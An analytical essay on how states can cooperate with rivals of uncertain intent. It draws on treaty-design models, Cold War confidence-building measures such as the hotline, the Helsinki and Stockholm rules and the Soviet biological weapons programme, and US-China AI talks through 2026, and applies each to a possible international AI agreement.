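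A transformationalist could reply that the ozone case began with the Vienna Convention of 1985, which set no targets, and that governments agreed on cuts only two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. The discussions took place as new chemicals became available, so the case does not show which was decisive. Bearce and Bondanella found that loosely organised bodies did not bring their members' voting closer together, which gives Downs some independent support.

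The ban on strong enforcement may be the strategy's weakest point. Across all fifty agreements, the depth of an agreement and the strength of its enforcement had a correlation of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Downs took this as a sign that governments accept large changes only if others will be punished for cheating. If so, an institution that gives up enforcement to attract doubtful states also gives up the means of deepening later. But the correlation may also arise because states find it easier to accept penalties in agreements they already expect to keep.

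### When punishing one member stops cooperation among the rest

A member with uncertain intentions can weaken an agreement after its rules are settled. If the only way to punish a violator is to stop complying, as in Downs and Rocke's three-state treaty, punishment also suspends cooperation among the other members. For example, members of a pollution treaty who retaliate by polluting harm one another as well as the violator.

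Suppose two reliable states gain 3 each per year from cooperating with each other, and 4 each if a third state also complies. The third state complies for three years and violates the agreement in the fourth, when the others gain only 3. They suspend cooperation in the fifth year and gain nothing. Each reliable state gains 15 over the five years, the same as it would have gained without the third state. If violations are more frequent, the third state's membership leaves the others worse off.

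Mistaken accusations have the same effect, and they are more likely when members already suspect the newcomer. Downs notes that members can demand stronger evidence before they retaliate, although their leaders may then be accused of ignoring violations. They can also choose punishments that fall mainly on the violator, such as a fine, the loss of a promised loan, or a halt to talks on another subject. An AI agreement would need such a penalty more than most agreements, because if the only response to a secret training run were for everyone else to resume dangerous training, a single violation could undo the agreement.

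### Letting each state adopt a different limit

In the five-state example, the largest total, 26, came from admitting everyone and allowing different limits. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that this holds for a large class of agreements. The trade-off between breadth and depth arises from the assumption that every member must adopt the same level.

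Gilligan imagines two states that care about a shared body of water and a third that does not. Adding the third state gives the first two no reason to pollute more, because the third wants freedom to pollute for itself and gains nothing from its neighbours' pollution. All three are better off if the first two accept strict limits and the third accepts a weak limit that is still below its current pollution.

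In the formal model, the payoff of state i is

U_i = −(x_i − z_i)² − Σ x_j²

Here x_i is how much state i pollutes, z_i is how much it would pollute if it considered only itself, and the sum covers the pollution x_j of every other state. Without a treaty, each state pollutes z_i. A randomly chosen state proposes a treaty with a list of members and a pollution limit for each. If any invited state refuses, bargaining continues with another proposal. Each member must do at least as well by accepting as by waiting for another offer, and at least as well by complying as by cheating and being punished.

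Gilligan works through a case with five states, four with a z of 1 and a reluctant fifth with a z of 2.

| Agreement | Proposer's pollution | Each of the next three | Reluctant state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Four states, without the reluctant one | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.5 |
| All five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.2 |

The reluctant state cuts its pollution by only a third, but three of the others cut theirs much further than they would without it. Because they benefit from its cut, the proposer can ask more of them before they would prefer to reject the treaty. The proposer cuts slightly less itself, but the combined pollution of the first four states still falls from about 1.5 to 0.8.

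The postwar trade system fits this result. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60 per cent of the world's market economies. Its founders did not keep out protectionist states for the sake of deeper commitments, and India soon joined. The Montreal Protocol, which also let members commit to different levels, took effect with members that accounted for 82 per cent of the world's CFC consumption. The European monetary union, by contrast, needed a single money supply, so its members set strict entry conditions and debated whether a core group should go first. These cases are suggestive, but GATT members could deny low tariffs to outsiders, which Gilligan's model does not cover. Statistical comparisons across many treaties have also found little sign of a trade-off between breadth and depth when agreements are founded.

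In the model, the reluctant state would be better off outside the treaty, where it could benefit from the others' cuts without making any. It accepts because the treaty fails unless every invited state agrees. Real treaties usually take effect without everyone, so a doubtful rival can wait for others to sign.

The model also assumes that everyone knows what every state wants. When limits differ, a state gets a better deal if others believe it is reluctant. If a state with a z of 1 could pass for one with a z of 2, it might obtain a limit of 1.34 and not have to cut its pollution at all. Separate limits therefore reduce dilution but give governments a reason to hide their intentions. Bluffing about pollution that others can measure is hard, but governments can much more easily misrepresent their plans for AI systems that do not yet exist.

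### Which AI rules need one common limit?

In Gilligan's model, a state does not care whether it restrains itself more than others do. AI rivals often care a great deal, because a government that limits its own most advanced systems may fear that a less restrained rival will overtake it. The next table adds this fear to the original five-state example. In the middle column, no state will adopt a limit more than 2 deeper than that of the least restrained of the five, whether or not the least restrained state is a member. In the last column, no state will adopt a limit any deeper than the least restrained state's.

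| Arrangement | Total if states ignore others' limits | Total if they go at most 2 deeper | Total if they go no deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five, one common limit | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The three most willing states alone | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| All five, each with its own limit | 26 | 17 | 10 |

Fear of being overtaken reverses the case for a small club. If the three willing states will not commit more deeply than their rivals outside, they achieve nothing alone. Separate limits also stop helping, because every state copies the least restrained one. A broad agreement at a depth of 2 is then the best any of these arrangements can achieve, so excluding the reluctant states to protect its depth would be a mistake.

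A ceiling on the power of the AI systems that a state may train for military use probably belongs in the last column. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to accept a lower ceiling than the other. A common ceiling is also necessary when one exception could defeat its purpose. Half of a planned cut in pollution still brings part of the benefit, but if an AI system that anyone could use to design a biological weapon leaked from one country, other countries' restraint would not undo the harm.

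An institution can set different ceilings for different members, but this causes resentment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member, and India has long cited this inequality as a reason for refusing to sign.

Members do not all need the same reporting duties. If one government reports AI accidents within three days and another within a month, the slower reports are still useful, and the faster government loses little by reporting sooner. An uncertain state can therefore join with a weak duty without lowering anyone else's. Testing AI models is different, since everyone must use the same method for results to be comparable. But Koremenos and colleagues point out that states gain nothing by cheating on an agreed technical standard and benefit when more states adopt it, so there is little reason to restrict membership.

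Many AI rules fall between these cases. A requirement to protect models from theft might suit separate levels, because each country's security helps keep dangerous models from criminals. But if the requirement slowed development, governments might refuse a stricter version than their rivals accepted. Negotiators would have to judge how much each rule affects the competition between countries before they could estimate how much a reluctant member would dilute it.

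### The cost of waiting

A state outside an agreement remains free to do what the members have given up. In 1997 more than a hundred governments were ready to sign the Ottawa treaty on landmines without the United States, Russia, China, India or Pakistan. Downs defended their decision not to wait, because mines were a serious problem in many of their countries. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. The ban did a great deal of good without the major military powers, but the threat from one of them eventually weakened some members' commitment.

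Downs accepted that a small agreement is worth making only if it brings substantial benefits by itself. His example was a ban on anti-missile research among developing countries, which would achieve little because they were not the ones likely to do it. He suggested that in such cases it may be better to include every state, or to leave out at most a handful of difficult ones at first.

Whether waiting is worthwhile also depends on how quickly each kind of agreement improves. In the five-state example without rivalry, the small club starts with a total of 18 and the broad agreement with 10. If the broad agreement deepens by one unit per state every five years, it reaches 20 after ten years and overtakes a club that has admitted nobody. But if the club has persuaded one outsider to accept its limit of 6, the club's total is 24. This comparison assumes nothing irreversible happens in the meantime,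 such as an outsider building a dangerous system in the third year.

States left out at first can also be harder to admit later. Downs used Britain to argue for starting without reluctant states, since France and Germany would probably have integrated much more slowly if they had designed the European Community to suit Britain. But when Britain decided it wanted to join, the French president, Charles de Gaulle, vetoed its entry in 1963 and 1967. It joined in 1973, after the founders had agreed an agricultural policy that suited France better than Britain. Britain spent years disputing its contribution to the budget, and left in 2020. It might have been just as discontented as a founder, but because it joined late, it had to accept rules it had not helped to write.

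An excluded state may also form an institution of its own, as China proposed to do for AI in 2025. States that join it then have less need to join the original one, and the two groups may write incompatible rules.

Members can shorten the wait by putting outsiders at a disadvantage. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined, so outsiders lost access to a market, though they still benefited from the protected ozone layer. Amodei's proposed chip-sharing coalition could put similar pressure on governments that wanted to build AI. But outsiders would have a strong reason to develop their own chips, and the longer they had to develop them, the less they would gain by joining.

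## What did Cold War confidence-building reveal about Soviet intentions?

Western governments had to deal with the Soviet Union before they understood its aims, because each side had nuclear missiles that could reach the other in about half an hour. From 1963 they agreed with Moscow on a series of confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, notice of military exercises and visits by observers, meant to lower the fear of attack without cutting arms. The Soviet Union did not have to prove anything before taking part, so the measures gave Western governments more than 25 years' experience of including a rival. They could learn about Soviet intentions from a measure only if an exploitative Soviet Union would have responded to it differently from a cooperative one.

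### The hotline and the rules at sea

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took many hours to arrive. The following June their governments signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) on a direct link between Washington and Moscow "for use in time of emergency". American officials wanted to reserve the link for cases such as a military crisis that moved too fast for normal consultation, according to *Hotline*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists.

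Neither side learned much about the other's aims from the hotline agreement. A government that planned to expand at its rival's expense would still want to avoid an accidental nuclear war, and it could use the hotline to lie or threaten. In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to warn that Moscow might take military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. Lyndon Johnson responded by moving American warships closer.

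A message can be informative if the other side can check it. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, Jimmy Carter protested over the hotline, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited them. Carter called the reply false because Soviet forces had just killed the Afghan leader. The hotline gave Brezhnev a chance to mislead Carter, who learned far more from the invasion. Carter said publicly that the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet aims more than anything else in his time in office.

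The second measure dealt with dangerous behaviour at sea. In the 1960s Soviet and American ships bumped into one another, and aircraft from both sides made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and they signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow in May 1972. According to FAS, crews must stay out of the other side's formations, keep surveillance ships at a safe distance, and not simulate attacks or shine lights at the bridges of the other side's ships. The two navies also meet every year to review incidents.

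The agreement faced a severe test in 1980. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the United States sent the USS *Harlan County* to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea that spring. American officials claimed that Soviet ships and aircraft broke the rules six times between 11 and 18 April, and two more incidents followed. With Soviet troops in Afghanistan, the US Navy considered postponing the annual review in Moscow. A legal adviser argued that the Soviets could then claim that the United States had broken the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain. The Americans went but refused the usual lavish hospitality, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

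Both navies changed their behaviour as a result of the meetings. In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when Americans raised a pattern of harassment, "those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s.

An exploitative Soviet Union would also have had little reason not to comply, because a collision could damage its own ships and start a crisis it had not chosen. Soviet compliance therefore showed that Moscow wanted to avoid accidents, but not whether it wanted to dominate Europe. The Barents Sea incidents are also hard to interpret, because the Soviet Navy was protecting the waters where it kept its missile submarines, and a purely defensive power would have wanted to drive off observers too.

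### Helsinki and the voluntary rules

The Soviet Union wanted a European conference that would confirm the borders left by the Second World War. Thirty-five states, including the United States and Canada, signed *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975) of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe. In its section on military confidence-building, they agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops and to invite observers to some of them. Both commitments were voluntary, and each host decided which countries to invite. On Soviet territory, the notice commitment covered only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of the country's European borders.

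NATO governments wanted these measures because they worried about Soviet military pressure on other European states and about ambiguous Soviet military activities. American officials later called the measures essentially an American invention, but Darilek (1998) credits the neutral and nonaligned states and says that neither superpower genuinely welcomed them.

The US Department of State's declassified *Background Paper on Soviet CBM Policy* (1977) examined the early Soviet record and concluded that Moscow had accepted confidence-building measures as one of the concessions needed to get the Final Act. Moscow had bargained hard to limit that concession, answering a proposal for 60 days' notice with an offer of five. Its signature was therefore better evidence of how much it wanted the Final Act than of a wish for openness.

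In January 1976 the Soviet Union gave its first notice, of an exercise called Kavkaz in the Caucasus. Its defence ministry called in foreign military attachés on a Sunday to give exactly 21 days' warning. It said about 25,000 troops would take part, though analysts thought there might be far fewer. If so, the Soviet Union was giving notice it did not have to give, to improve its record. It invited observers from five nearby countries, two of them NATO members, and treated them courteously but showed them little of military interest. An exercise near Leningrad that June followed the same pattern.

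An exploitative Soviet Union could have done all this and given up almost nothing. The exercises were minor, and Moscow chose both the visitors and what they saw. The analysts also found evidence of a divided government. The foreign ministry apparently wanted to comply, while military officers suspected that notice and observers would help Western spies. Kavkaz looked like a compromise in which the diplomats got an exercise to announce and the defence ministry chose and ran it, so Western governments were observing the outcome of that dispute rather than a single set of Soviet aims.

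The Soviet record of openness about military exercises worsened when secrecy was more useful. In September 1980, just after strikes in Poland had led to the independent trade union Solidarity, the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact alliance held an exercise in East Germany with about 40,000 troops. NATO (1980) complained that the notice omitted the exact dates and that no observers had been invited. A year later, while pressing Polish leaders to suppress Solidarity, the Soviet Union held Zapad 81 in the western part of its territory. A British minister told Parliament that Soviet press reports suggested about 100,000 troops (Hansard, 1982). Moscow gave notice only in the most general terms, invited no observers and did not respond to Western requests for more information.

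Western governments could learn more about Soviet intentions from Zapad 81 than from Kavkaz, because openness about Zapad 81 would have reduced the pressure on Poland. A Soviet Union that valued the rules would have been open anyway. But the evidence was not conclusive, since a government afraid of losing an ally might also hide its forces for what it saw as defensive reasons.

The voluntary rules were a weak test partly because the West also looked for ways round them. Unredacted (2014), the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains secret American documents, reports that US officials discussed calling Reforger, a large yearly transfer of American troops to Europe, a "military movement". The Final Act asked for notice of manoeuvres but not of movements. Western governments gave notice more often and in more detail than the Warsaw Pact. But a state with no plan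 to attack could also try to avoid giving notice, so Soviet evasion was weaker evidence of such a plan.

### The Able Archer scare

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for launching nuclear weapons. It followed large troop exercises and took place when relations with the Soviet Union were very poor. A Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner that September, and the United States was about to place new missiles in Western Europe. Some Soviet officials may have believed the exercise was cover for a real attack.

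The evidence for a serious scare is what NATO did differently that year and what Soviet forces did. Unredacted lists a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers in 170 flights, moves between headquarters, new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and several slips in which people called bomber flights nuclear strikes. The Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer spying for Britain, reported that Moscow had sent urgent warnings to its stations abroad. In 1990 an American presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

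Others think the danger has been exaggerated. In 1984, American intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders had not seen a real risk of imminent war and that much of their war talk was propaganda against the new missiles. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used Warsaw Pact archives to argue that Soviet commanders followed the exercise closely but did not expect an attack. Limited alerts fit both accounts, because a cautious military might order them whether it feared an attack or merely wanted to be ready. There is good evidence of alarm among intelligence officers and some air units, but much weaker evidence of it among top leaders.

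This dispute bears on Soviet intentions because fear and aggression can produce the same behaviour. If Soviet leaders really expected a first strike, some of their arms buildup may have been defensive. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn that many senior Soviet officials were genuinely afraid of the United States. But a government that was not afraid would have pretended to be if it wanted to stop the American missiles.

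Unredacted argues that proper notice of the autumn exercises would have reduced the risk of misunderstanding, though the American records for 1983 were still secret and it only inferred that Washington gave no notice. Notice of troop exercises would have done little about the most alarming part, a rehearsal of nuclear release by headquarters staff. The Helsinki rules covered manoeuvres by large numbers of troops, so they did not apply to Able Archer itself. The hotline was available, but a leader who suspects a surprise attack has little reason to believe the other side's denial.

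### Stockholm and inspection without refusal

A new conference on military confidence-building opened in Stockholm two months after Able Archer. NATO presented its proposals at the start, but the talks made little progress for more than two years. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. In August 1986 the Soviet Union reversed its position on inspections, and its chief negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, said it would have to accept them until other states had used up an agreed quota, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK On-Site Checks in Breakthrough at Talks*. The conference reached an agreement within weeks.

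Both sides compromised on how large a military exercise had to be to require notice. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that NATO had first asked for a threshold of 6,000 troops and then 9,000, while the Soviets had wanted 16,000. They settled on 13,000. The final terms are in the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986).

| | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 |
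|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Politically binding, though not a treaty |
| Exercises that require notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Notice period | 21 days | 42 days |
| Observers | Host chooses whom to invite | Host must invite every state if 17,000 or more troops take part |
| Soviet territory covered | A 250-kilometre border strip | Everything west of the Urals |
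| Inspection | None | On request, without a right of refusal |

Any state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection. The host had to reply within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors then had 48 hours to examine the area from the ground, the air or both. The host could dispute the reasons for the request but could not delay the inspection on those grounds. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. Inspectors could not enter military installations or look inside vehicles. Exercises that began without warning to the troops were exempt from the 42 days' notice, and needed observers only if they lasted more than 72 hours.

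The rules on the largest exercises made another Zapad 81 much harder. States could not hold an exercise with more than 75,000 troops unless they had announced it by 15 November two calendar years earlier. Under that rule, the Soviet Union would have had to announce Zapad 81 by November 1979, nine months before Solidarity existed. It could still have broken the rule, but the other states would have known at once. Under the Helsinki rules, it could give a vague notice and claim to have complied.

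The new terms also covered transfers of at least 13,000 troops into Europe from outside, which closed the loophole that American officials had considered using for Reforger. They did not cover headquarters exercises like Able Archer, because the thresholds applied only to field activities.

At a congressional hearing a few days after the agreement, Robert Barry, who led the American delegation, called mandatory inspection perhaps the most significant advance. The Soviet Union, he said, had never before agreed in an East–West accord to inspection of military activities on its territory (Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, *Implementation of the Helsinki Accords*, 1986). But he contrasted Moscow's statements about openness with its refusal to let inspectors use aircraft from neutral countries, to name the divisions in its exercises, as Western states had done since 1975, or to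 exchange data on its permanently stationed forces. The commission's chairman, Senator Alfonse D'Amato, doubted that a government that violated its own citizens' rights would respect security agreements.

The limits on inspection made it easier for an exploitative state to accept. Four people in one area for two days could learn little about an army the size of the Soviet one, which American satellites already watched. Lundin regards the acceptance of on-site inspection as a breakthrough in principle, though there were too few inspections to do much to prevent a surprise attack. Lundin also notes that military establishments in several countries, not only the Soviet Union, strongly resisted it. Accepting inspection was still evidence about Gorbachev, who had overruled officers with a long habit of secrecy. A leader who intended to intimidate Eastern Europe with troop movements again would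 have been less likely to overrule them.

Compliance improved quickly. In 1987 the United States suspected that an exercise near Minsk involved more than the 15,000 troops the Soviets had announced and demanded an inspection. The Soviets complied almost immediately (Los Angeles Times, 1987). British ministers told Parliament that the Warsaw Pact had held eight exercises in 1987 large enough for observers (Hansard, 1988) and that its exercises had complied with the rules (Hansard, 1989).

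However, the Warsaw Pact gave notice of only 32 exercises for 1987, while Western experts had predicted about 80 a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*. The 32 include the first exercise, held in Czechoslovakia, and the 31 that the Los Angeles Times' *1st War Games Observed Under East-West Pact* (1987) reported as still to come. The experts may have been wrong, or the Warsaw Pact may have made its exercises smaller or less frequent. If it kept them just under 13,000 troops to avoid attention, it was obeying the rules without sharing their purpose. Even so, many small exercises are less threatening than one large one, so the rules would have reduced the danger whatever the motive.

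### The secret biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It came into force in 1975, and the Soviet Union was one of the three governments that administered its membership. The convention had no inspectors. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

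The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), describe Biopreparat, a network of institutes set up in the early 1970s that used civilian medical and pharmaceutical work as cover. Its scientists worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. The programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people.

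In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials publicly raised the outbreak in 1980, but they could not demand access to the site. Without inspectors, outsiders could not tell whether they were dealing with a cooperative government that had a tainted-meat problem or an exploitative one that had a weapons plant, since either would have blamed the meat. American and Russian scientists settled the question in the early 1990s, when they mapped where the victims had been on the day of the release and found that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the facility.

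In September 1986, the month of the Stockholm agreement, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information on high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The Soviet Union left its biological weapons programme out of its declarations, so it was filing false reports about its biological institutes while accepting foreign inspectors at army exercises. Western governments would have been right to infer from Stockholm that it would be more honest about troop movements, but not that it would be more honest in general.

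Western intelligence got its best evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and fled to Britain in October 1989. The British and American governments pressed Gorbachev privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited several institutes, where Soviet hosts obstructed them and denied any offensive work. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

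How much responsibility Gorbachev bears is disputed. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who emigrated to the United States, said that Gorbachev approved an ambitious plan for the programme in the mid-1980s. Party documents show that he knew about it by 1990 at the latest. He may have wanted to end the Cold War while keeping these weapons as insurance, or he may have been unwilling to fight the military and the weapons institutes on yet another issue. Discovering the programme did not lead Western leaders to conclude that his other policies were a deception. By then they had seen him make concessions that were much harder to dismiss.

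### Did Gorbachev's concessions change Western minds?

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd used the end of the Cold War to illustrate how costly signals build trust, and he credited Gorbachev's concessions with changing Western views.

The first large concession was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987. The Soviet Union agreed to destroy 1,846 missiles, and the United States 846, according to FAS. Inspectors watched the destruction. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie recalls leading the first American team, which had complete access to the missiles at the Kapustin Yar test site before the Soviets destroyed one of them. But the treaty would also have been a good deal for an exploitative state. It removed American missiles in West Germany that could have hit Soviet territory within minutes, and left the Soviet Union with its long-range missiles and its large army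 in Eastern Europe.

Gorbachev then began to give up that army's advantages. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that he would unilaterally cut Soviet forces by 500,000 soldiers and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Soviet troops finished leaving Afghanistan in February 1989. When communist governments in Eastern Europe fell later that year, he did not send in the army, as earlier leaders had done in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. In 1990 he accepted a united Germany inside NATO.

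Western views changed gradually. Reagan said in Moscow in May 1988 that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era. Yet in January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the new national security adviser, said that the Cold War was not over and suggested that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western alliance. The new administration spent months reviewing its policy. By the end of 1989 few officials still shared these doubts. This fits Kydd's explanation, since the doubters remained unconvinced after the Stockholm inspections and the missile treaty, but most changed their minds after the Soviet Union lost Eastern Europe.

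The next table uses Bayes' rule and made-up numbers to show how this could happen for a Western official who initially sees only a 10 per cent chance that the Soviet Union is cooperative.

| Soviet step | How much likelier from a cooperative state | Chance that the Soviet Union is cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1986 | | 10% |
| Accepts inspection at Stockholm | 1.5 times | 14% |
| Destroys more missiles than the United States | 2 times | 25% |
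| Cuts its army without a deal | 3 times | 50% |
| Lets its Eastern European allies go | 10 times | 91% |

The official would still have reached a final figure of 87 per cent without knowing about Stockholm. The measure was the first sign of a change, but on these numbers it made little difference to the conclusion.

The main objection to Kydd is that the concessions may not have been much of a sacrifice. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), emphasised that the Soviet economy was stagnating and that its empire and army had become too expensive. An exploitative state in decline might also retreat, to recover and compete again later. If the missile treaty and the troop cuts were each only 1.5 times likelier from a cooperative state, and the release of Eastern Europe only five times, the final figure would fall to 65 per cent. But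 a state that planned to recover would try to keep what it could not easily regain, and the Soviet Union gave up the territory through which it would have had to attack Western Europe. Economic decline explains Gorbachev's need to cut spending better than his decision to let his allies leave without getting anything in return.

Personal contact may also have mattered more than Kydd's model allows. In Yarhi-Milo's study, Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, revised their views partly because of their meetings with Gorbachev and his foreign minister. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw the same concessions but remained suspicious.

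### What scientists' contacts contributed

Another explanation begins before Gorbachev. Emanuel Adler argued in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) that a group of American experts developed the main ideas of nuclear arms control in the late 1950s and early 1960s and passed them to Soviet scientists and officials through private conferences and official talks. One of these ideas was that building missile defences could make a country less safe, since its rival would build more missiles to overwhelm them. Adler thought these shared ideas helped make the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences possible.

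Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) follows similar contacts to the end of the Cold War. He argues that Soviet scientists who knew Western colleagues brought proposals for test bans and troop cuts to their own leaders. Power in the Soviet system was so concentrated that outsiders usually had no influence, but a scientist who won the leader's confidence could change policy quickly. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov had Gorbachev's confidence. In 1986 he helped arrange for American seismologists to set up monitoring equipment near the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan, a few weeks before Moscow agreed to inspections at the Stockholm talks.

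Evangelista's account explains why Soviet policy changed better than it explains why Western governments noticed. If contacts with Western scientists persuaded Soviet advisers, that socialization could explain why Gorbachev offered concessions. It does not explain why Scowcroft believed him, since Scowcroft trusted tank withdrawals more than physicists' opinions. The argument also depends on Gorbachev's appointment, because many of the same scientists had failed to persuade Brezhnev.

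Contacts between scientists could also mislead. In April 1988 Soviet doctors visited the United States and told American scientists that contaminated meat had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths, and some of the Americans found this convincing. A government can choose which scientists travel and what they may say, so it may be deceiving others even when its scientists are sincere.

### Did the measures follow political change?

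Marie-France Desjardins argued in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1996) that governments agree on meaningful measures once they have decided to improve relations, while hostile governments reject or misuse them. She thought advocates had oversold the idea that small military agreements gradually turn rivals into partners.

The Stockholm conference supports her argument. NATO tabled its main proposals in January 1984, and Barry said that most of them ended up in the agreement. By then the Soviet Union had a new leader, while the proposals had hardly changed. The Helsinki record also fits, since the Soviet Union gave careful notice in 1976, when relations were fairly good, and poor notice during the Polish crisis. If the measures had been building confidence by themselves, the record should have improved as both sides gained experience.

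The Incidents at Sea agreement is harder for her to explain, because it kept working after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the two navies kept meeting through the worst years of the early 1980s. But it did not improve the wider relationship, and it survived largely because neither navy wanted collisions. Her criticism applies better to the claim that confidence-building measures transform rivals than to the claim that they prevent accidents.

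Confidence-building measures can also help a policy change along once it has begun. Barry expected the first inspections to help negotiators design the more demanding checks that arms reductions would need, and the Soviet Union accepted far more intrusive inspection in the missile treaty, fifteen months after the Stockholm agreement. Gorbachev might have accepted it anyway. But Stockholm gave Soviet officers a year of practice in admitting foreigners and Western governments a record of compliance to cite against domestic critics. One such critic, Dewey (1987), argued in *The Verification Issue* that past Soviet violations made strict verification perhaps the most critical part of any new treaty.

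The Helsinki process may have influenced Soviet politics more through its human-rights commitments than through its military ones. Dissidents in Moscow and Eastern Europe formed groups to monitor whether their governments kept these promises, and a study published by the US National Defense University calls the process one of the most successful campaigns of the Cold War. The Soviet Union imprisoned many of the monitors, and in October 1986 D'Amato counted 41 still in prison. Gorbachev's reformers could later appeal to the commitments, but until then Western governments learned about Soviet intentions mainly from the arrests.

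The Vienna Document, which succeeded the Stockholm rules, was still in force when Russia gathered troops around Ukraine in early 2022. That February, Ukraine used the document's procedures to ask Russia to explain the buildup, and Russia did not answer. A cooperative government running a routine exercise could easily have replied, so Russia's silence was evidence of its intentions, though American intelligence agencies had already been warning of an invasion for months.

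## What have AI talks with China, and AI bodies without it, revealed?

Western governments learned most about Soviet intentions when Moscow had something to lose by complying. Neither side has yet had much to lose by taking part in the official AI talks that the United States and China began in 2024. Over the same period, Western governments invited China to some of their AI meetings but not others, which allows a rough comparison of inclusion and exclusion.

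| Date and place | Who took part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024, Geneva | American security officials and Chinese diplomats | No joint statement |
| 16 November 2024, Lima | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | Statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026, Beijing | Donald Trump and Xi | Agreement to hold new AI talks |
| 20–21 September 2026, New York | Economic officials | American proposal for alerts about AI incidents |
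| 23–25 September 2026, Washington | Trump and Xi | Standing dialogue and incident channel |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Understanding on human control, which each side described differently |

### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed to start AI talks when they met in California in November 2023. At the talks in Geneva six months later, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese one. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their industry. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

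Americans could take China's protest against the chip restrictions as a sign that Beijing cared about chips and not about safety, especially as it had put a diplomat in charge and not an AI specialist. Because Washington had raised Chinese misuse of AI, Chinese officials could conclude that it wanted to discuss China's conduct but not its own. Neither inference is strong. The restrictions were slowing Chinese companies whatever Beijing's intentions were, so a cooperative China would have protested too. A cooperative American government would also have raised Chinese misuse.

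In May 2024, six months before the Lima statement, the American arms-control official Paul Dean publicly urged China and Russia to match an existing promise by the United States, Britain and France that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. China agreed in Lima, and the American and Chinese governments both put the commitment in writing.

The promise required almost nothing new of Beijing. The Communist Party guards its control over nuclear weapons, so even an exploitative Chinese government would be unlikely to let a machine launch them. The promise also left both countries free to use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend targets, which could influence a leader's decision without making it.

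If the promise was so easy to make, China's delay is harder to explain. Beijing may have wanted something in return for even an easy statement. It may also have feared that the statement would lead to unwanted talks about its growing arsenal. China has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and its officials resented the United States' refusal to do the same.

### Two accounts of the September agreement

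Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new AI talks, though the atmosphere was unfriendly. According to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies.

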